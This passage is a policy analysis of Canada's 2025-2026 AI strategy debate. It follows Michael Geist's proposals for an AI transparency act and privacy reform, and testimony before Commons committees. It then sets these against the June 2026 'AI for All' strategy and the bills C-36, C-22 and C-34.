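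The count is still useful for checking ISED's emphasis. More entries mentioned environmental harms than productivity. ISED discussed the environment repeatedly in its section on the public responses, but left it out of the key themes at the front of the summary and reduced it in the conclusion to a call for renewable energy. BetaKit asked Solomon's office how ISED had weighted the responses. A spokesperson pointed to the published summary and data but did not answer the question. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation on digital policy, was less concerned. She told BetaKit that such summaries are meant to give "a flavour" of the discussion.

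### Solomon and Geist before MPs

At the ethics committee on 5 February, the day after Geist's post, Solomon said the coming strategy was "shaped by real input" from the public, the task force, researchers, workers and industry leaders. If he read the advisers' reports himself, as he told MPs, ISED's softened version may not have misled him about their advice, but it could still have misled everyone who read only the summary. Solomon could hardly have read all 64,600 public answers, so he had to rely much more on the pipeline for those. Geist had not tested how the pipeline handled them.

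Geist returned to the subject on 23 March before the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. Guglielmin, an MP, attributed the phrase "consultation theatre" to him and took it to mean that the outcome was predetermined. Geist said that ISED's reports on what it had heard felt more like "what we want you to think we heard". He did not say that the government had decided the outcome in advance, and he did not use the phrase "consultation theatre" in his reply or in his February post.

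He accepted that ISED had highlighted important issues, but he thought its emphasis did not reflect the main concerns of the experts "nor, frankly, the public". He gave the committee no evidence about the public, and BetaKit's count a month later only partly supports him. He criticized the deadline more bluntly than he had in the autumn, saying that confidence in such consultations requires "something more than a 30-day sprint". In his opening statement, he had urged the government to act on what it hears from stakeholders, "not on what it would like to hear".

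## Turning advice into policy: what Geist proposed and what the June 2026 strategy contained

Soon after the October 2025 consultation closed, Geist discussed his brief submission on his podcast and played clips of his testimony to the Commons Heritage committee, which was studying many of the same issues (Geist, 2025, *The Debate Over Canada’s AI Strategy*). He presented a fuller programme to the Commons industry committee on 23 March 2026. He wanted two new laws, one on AI transparency and one on privacy. Much of the rest was a warning against passing certain other laws.

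### A transparency act instead of a general AI law

According to the transcript of the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Geist wanted an AI transparency act to impose three duties:

- AI companies would have to make their corporate policies public.
- They would have to disclose which works they include in large language models, so that creators know enough to ask for removal.
- They would have to report on attempts by governments and police to target users or remove content.

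Geist thinks people distrust AI largely because they can't see how AI companies operate. His example was the shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in early 2026, which raised questions about when OpenAI bans users and when it reports them to the police. He said it shouldn't take a meeting between the minister and company executives to find out.

Some politicians wanted to deal with the problem by adding chatbots to online harms legislation. In Law Bytes' *The Privacy and Surveillance Risks of AI Chatbot Reporting to Police* (2026), Geist argued that neither the earlier Online Harms Act nor existing models for AI laws suited the problem. The Act had exempted private messages and did not require companies to monitor users proactively. He told the industry committee that extending it to chatbots would mean gutting those protections. He preferred to require companies to publish their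 policies and apply them consistently, and to hold them liable if they broke them.

A company that is liable only for breaking its own policies has reason to promise very little. Publishing those policies might embarrass it into promising more, but the three duties Geist proposed set no minimum for what it must promise.

Geist also warned against reviving AIDA under a new name. He said the European approach behind it had "failed to find broad support" and even France had slowly backed away from risk-based rules. When an MP asked him in October about a middle ground between the American and European approaches, he said Canada was struggling to find one.

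The two experts who testified beside him in March disagreed. Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria who has studied privacy policy for over 40 years, found it hard to imagine Canada without an "overarching statutory framework for AI". He wanted a ban on the most manipulative systems, compulsory risk assessments for high-risk ones and a remedy for people wronged by automated decisions. He thought the EU's categories were "about right". Because AI will affect nearly every part of life, he also wanted the government to consider citizens' assemblies instead of relying on the usual stakeholder consultation.

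Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who founded Mila, blamed Europe's lag in AI on a lack of confidence and risk-averse investors, and saw the same problems in Canada. He called it a myth that regulation was the cause. He said all but one of the American companies had accepted the requirements of the European rules and code of practice. He wanted companies to disclose how they manage risk and to show that their systems won't cause harms that scientists can anticipate.

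Neither side gave the committee much evidence about investment. France's retreat shows that the EU's rules have lost political support, but it doesn't show that they drove companies away. The companies' acceptance of the code shows that large developers can tolerate it, but is little evidence about start-ups.

Bengio and Geist both wanted more transparency, but they disagreed mainly about whether a company should also have to show that its product is safe. Geist's proposal would let a company release a product after disclosing that it had hardly tested it. Disclosure also might not help a job applicant whom an automated system had wrongly rejected, whereas Bennett's proposal included a remedy.

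### Privacy law and data sovereignty

Geist wanted Parliament to pass a modern privacy law before anything else. He said there was a consensus that the existing law was badly out of date, and that a new one would protect data used in AI and fix weak enforcement. Bennett agreed that this was an "urgent first step".

Geist also thought that a stronger privacy law would do more for data sovereignty than building data centres in Canada. He argued that sovereignty depends on whether Canadian law governs Canadian data, not on where the servers are. The American CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even if they store it abroad. Geist said that even keeping the servers in Gatineau, across the river from Ottawa, would make no difference if Canadian privacy law didn't apply.

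Kelly DeRidder, a Conservative MP, suggested that hiring Canadian companies would solve the problem. She complained that $240 million in public money had gone indirectly to the American company CoreWeave for a data centre that a Canadian company could have built. Geist replied that Canadian ownership doesn't solve the problem either. He argued that almost any company big enough to keep the data secure will do enough business in the United States to be subject to American law, while a small company with no such ties can't afford the security.

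Geist's solution is a privacy law strong enough to work as a "blocking statute", which bars companies from handing data over to foreign authorities. Such a law would help, but an American court could still order a company to hand over data, and a company operating in both countries would then have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

Bennett shared Geist's worry about the CLOUD Act but also saw a role for rules that keep personal data in Canada and set much stricter conditions on sending it abroad. Bengio proposed a network of companies from countries outside the United States. Such a network might be big enough to provide security without depending on American business, which would answer Geist's point about size, but Canada can't create it alone.

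### Copyright and "more Canada in the training data"

Geist wants Canada to consider a text and data mining exception, a copyright rule that would let people copy works to analyse them by computer, including to train AI models. In his October statement to the Heritage committee, *We Need More Canada in the Training Data*, Geist (2025) argued that AI outputs rarely infringe copyright and that few lawsuits over training had so far led to liability. He also argued that developers would go elsewhere if Canada made training harder or more expensive than other countries did.

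Geist also made a cultural argument. Canada requires broadcasters to carry Canadian content, but a quota doesn't work for a chatbot. He thought such rules could lead AI companies to leave out Canadian works, making Canada less visible in their models' answers. He preferred transparency about datasets, cheaper access to data and public AI systems that encourage the use of Canadian material.

Chip Sutherland, an entertainment lawyer who manages the singer Feist, told the same hearing that using creative work without permission and payment "is stealing". According to the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Canadian Heritage*, he wanted MPs to reject any exemption for data mining. He did not object to AI training if there was a framework for permission and payment. He also wanted a formal right protecting artists' voices and likenesses.

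Véronique Guèvremont, a law professor at Laval University, testified that models trained mostly on English-language and Western works encourage uniform styles, and that Indigenous peoples' works are typically missing from training data. She also objected that developers generally use works without paying their creators. She cited a forecast, from an international confederation of authors' societies, that creators could lose nearly a quarter of their revenue by 2028. The confederation has an interest in a high figure, but the worry doesn't depend on the exact number.

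Geist pointed out that witnesses were complaining both that AI models left out Canadian culture and that AI companies used Canadian works without paying. The complaints are compatible if AI companies will pay for Canadian works, but not if they would rather do without them. Geist expects companies to do without them, and compared this with social media, where conventional news has become scarcer in Canada. Yet he told the industry committee in March that the copyright lawsuits were leading to "some market deals", so companies will evidently pay for some material.

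Geist was more accommodating about consent, and wanted website owners to be able to allow search indexing but refuse AI training. Many AI companies rely on robots.txt, the same file websites use to tell search engines not to index them. A separate choice is fair to creators, but if many refuse, the training data will include less Canadian content.

In March, Geist called copyright reform to address AI training "premature" because the courts were still working through the cases, yet in the next sentence he suggested adding an exception. Carys Craig, a York University law professor who testified later that day, offered a way to reconcile the two. She argued that Canada's fair dealing rules probably permit most text and data mining already, so an exception would just confirm the law and end the uncertainty. She also warned that compulsory licences would favour the richest companies and shut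 out academics and start-ups. Sutherland would be unlikely to accept that an exception only clarifies the law, since he believes copyright already forbids such mining.

### What was in "AI for All"

The strategy Carney launched on 4 June 2026 is 50 pages long and involves about $2.3 billion in spending. The table compares it with Geist's proposals, drawing mainly on the response he published the same day.

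| Issue | What Geist wanted | What the strategy contained |
|---|---|---|
| General AI law | No revival of AIDA | No AI-specific law |
| Transparency | An act with three duties | Further work over time, a reference to watermarking and a voluntary "Canada Trusted AI Certification" |
| Privacy | A modern law as the first priority | A promised bill with stronger penalties, recognizing privacy as a fundamental right |
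| Online safety | No extension of the old online harms bill to chatbots | A promised bill covering AI as well as social media |
| Copyright | A text and data mining exception | Nothing |
| Data sovereignty | Privacy law able to resist foreign demands | Infrastructure under Canadian control and law, but no specific legal fix |
| Access to data and AI | Available datasets and public AI systems | Support for open-source AI and new health data platforms |

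Geist liked more of the strategy than his headline, "AI for All, Details to Follow", implied. He praised the support for open-source AI as a way to depend less on a few proprietary systems and to lower costs for smaller companies. He thought the spending on health data was worthwhile and called the decision to drop an EU-style law "justifiable". He was also pleased that the government would help creators use AI, including through a $50 million Creative Technology Program, and that it had not imposed licensing requirements or narrowed fair dealing.

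But Geist called it "AI Strategy 1.0" and thought the government had put off most of the hard decisions. He wrote that spending money was the easy part. He found the lack of clear transparency requirements hard to understand. He saw privacy and online safety bills as necessary, but they would not deal with automated hiring decisions or police use of AI. He considered paying for domestic infrastructure "sovereignty theatre" without a law to resist foreign demands for data.

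In February, Geist forecast that audits, transparency and risk-based regulation would be key elements of the government's plans. He was mostly wrong. The strategy had no risk-based AI law, and on transparency it offered further work and a voluntary certificate.

Conservatives and independent experts also criticized the strategy as "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. The word "copyright" does not appear in it, although Solomon had promised the previous summer to address the subject, as Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’* reported. The omission suited Geist better than it suited Sutherland because it left fair dealing as it was while the courts worked through the lawsuits, but it also left the legal uncertainty that Craig wanted to end.

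Solomon defended the strategy mainly by arguing for AI adoption. In an interview with Nichols (2026) in *Q&A*, he called AI a foundational technology and said Canada needed sovereign digital alternatives. If AI is foundational, slow adoption could hold back the whole economy, and spending to encourage adoption makes sense. Geist also wanted adoption, but he thought clear laws would encourage it more than subsidies would.

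Solomon could also fairly say that by choosing privacy law over an AI act, the government kept to the regulatory focus he announced in June 2025. He has been more willing to create new institutions internationally. In December 2026 he called for a global AI safety board to be set up very quickly, according to *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026).

### The privacy bill

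The government soon filled in some of the missing details. It unveiled the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34) within days of the strategy and introduced a privacy bill, C-36, on 15 June. By late October, Parliament was debating both, along with a bill on police access to data, and Geist devoted a podcast episode to them. The show notes for *A Fall Update on Where Things Stand on Canadian Digital Policy Reforms* (Geist, 2026) list lawful access, social media, AI regulation and privacy among the subjects before Parliament, but not copyright.

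Bill C-36 is the government's third attempt to replace the private-sector privacy law, after bills in 2020 and 2022 failed. It would recognize privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026). The bill contains nothing like AIDA, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

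Geist welcomed the new rights and penalties but thought the government had made a big mistake on enforcement. The bill would move oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to a new commission that would also oversee online safety. Geist called it a "digital super-regulator". The new commission could issue binding orders and fines of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*. Bennett had also asked for stronger enforcement powers, but for the existing commissioner.

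Geist predicted that the new regulator would take years to establish, so the government was updating the law "for 2030 or later" instead of 2027. Officials told reporters that setting up the regulator could take up to 18 months after the bill becomes law, and that the Privacy Commissioner and the old law would stay in place during the transition. On that schedule, if the bill passed in early 2027, the regulator would be in place by the second half of 2028. Geist's date assumes further delays, which are plausible after two failed bills but still a guess.

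### Bill C-22 and the promise of privacy

The government was also pushing Bill C-22, a "lawful access" bill that would give police and security agencies more access to data held by telecommunications and online services. A Commons committee was reviewing it clause by clause on the day the strategy came out. Geist objects to its rules on metadata, which covers records such as which cell tower a phone connected to, but not the content of a call. The government could make providers keep these records for up to six months, including data they don't collect today. Geist (2026) warned in *The Bill C-22 Metadata Debate* that this could retroactively reveal the locations of millions of Canadians.

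On 4 June, Geist wrote that the government could not claim privacy as a fundamental right in the morning and enact mandatory retention in the afternoon. Protecting people from companies and helping police investigate crimes may be separate aims, but C-22 pursues the second by making companies hold more information about their customers. That leaves more to steal or misuse, however strict the privacy law is.

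The Senate changed the bill only modestly. Its national security committee adopted 11 amendments and tightened the definition of a "systemic vulnerability", as Geist (2026) reported in *Doubling Down on Metadata*. The most important amendment, which the government opposed, would require cabinet and the public safety minister to be satisfied that any obligation they impose is necessary and proportionate. The full Senate then voted 38 to 32 against a proposal to limit retention to data that providers already collect.

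On 3 December senators also rejected an encryption safeguard by 49 votes to 13, then passed the bill by 58 to 6 and returned it to the House of Commons. Senator Pierre Dalphond, who supported the bill, noted that its decryption clause follows an American law and asked why Canada should demand less of Apple or the messaging service Signal than the United States does. In *I Obviously Believe It Can*, Geist (2026) replied that the American law covers telecommunications carriers and expressly excludes messaging services. Signal has told committees in both houses that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its security.

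### Online safety and a second consultation

Geist was less critical of Bill C-34. He told the Heritage committee on 1 December that it provided "a strong foundation", especially its duty to act responsibly and its requirement that platforms design their services to protect children. But he wanted MPs to remove the ban on social media accounts for under-16s. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) cited early evidence from Australia and Britain that many children get around age checks, and noted that France's Constitutional Council had struck down the core of a similar law in August.

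Geist argued that everyone would have to prove their age, usually with a face scan that can't reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, or else with identity documents. The bill wouldn't require those scans and documents to stay in Canada. In June he had worried that age checks for chatbots would turn AI for All into "ID for All", and the social media ban raises much the same privacy problem. He suggested writing safety standards into the bill first and restricting young people's access only to platforms that fail to meet them.

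He also counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 of them to cabinet and 31 to the commission, which does not exist yet. These decisions include which platforms the law covers and what counts as adequate age verification. He made the same complaint about AIDA in 2023.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) put transparency to another consultation, which opened on 23 July and gave the public two months to respond, twice as long as the sprint. *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) lists the five areas it covered: identifying AI-generated content, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, providing better information about systems and their development, tracking serious incidents, and tracking AI agents.

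Geist answered with a submission that again proposed an AI transparency act, this time with annual reports on government and police demands for user data. In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026), he argued that the bills already before Parliament would not be enough. He did not expect C-36 to make automated decisions more transparent before 2030, and thought C-34's labelling rule for synthetic content would not fully address misleading material.

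ISED's question about how companies develop their systems could lead to disclosure of training data. None of its five areas mentions government or police demands for user information. Those demands would become a more pressing issue if C-22 passes and providers have to keep months of metadata.
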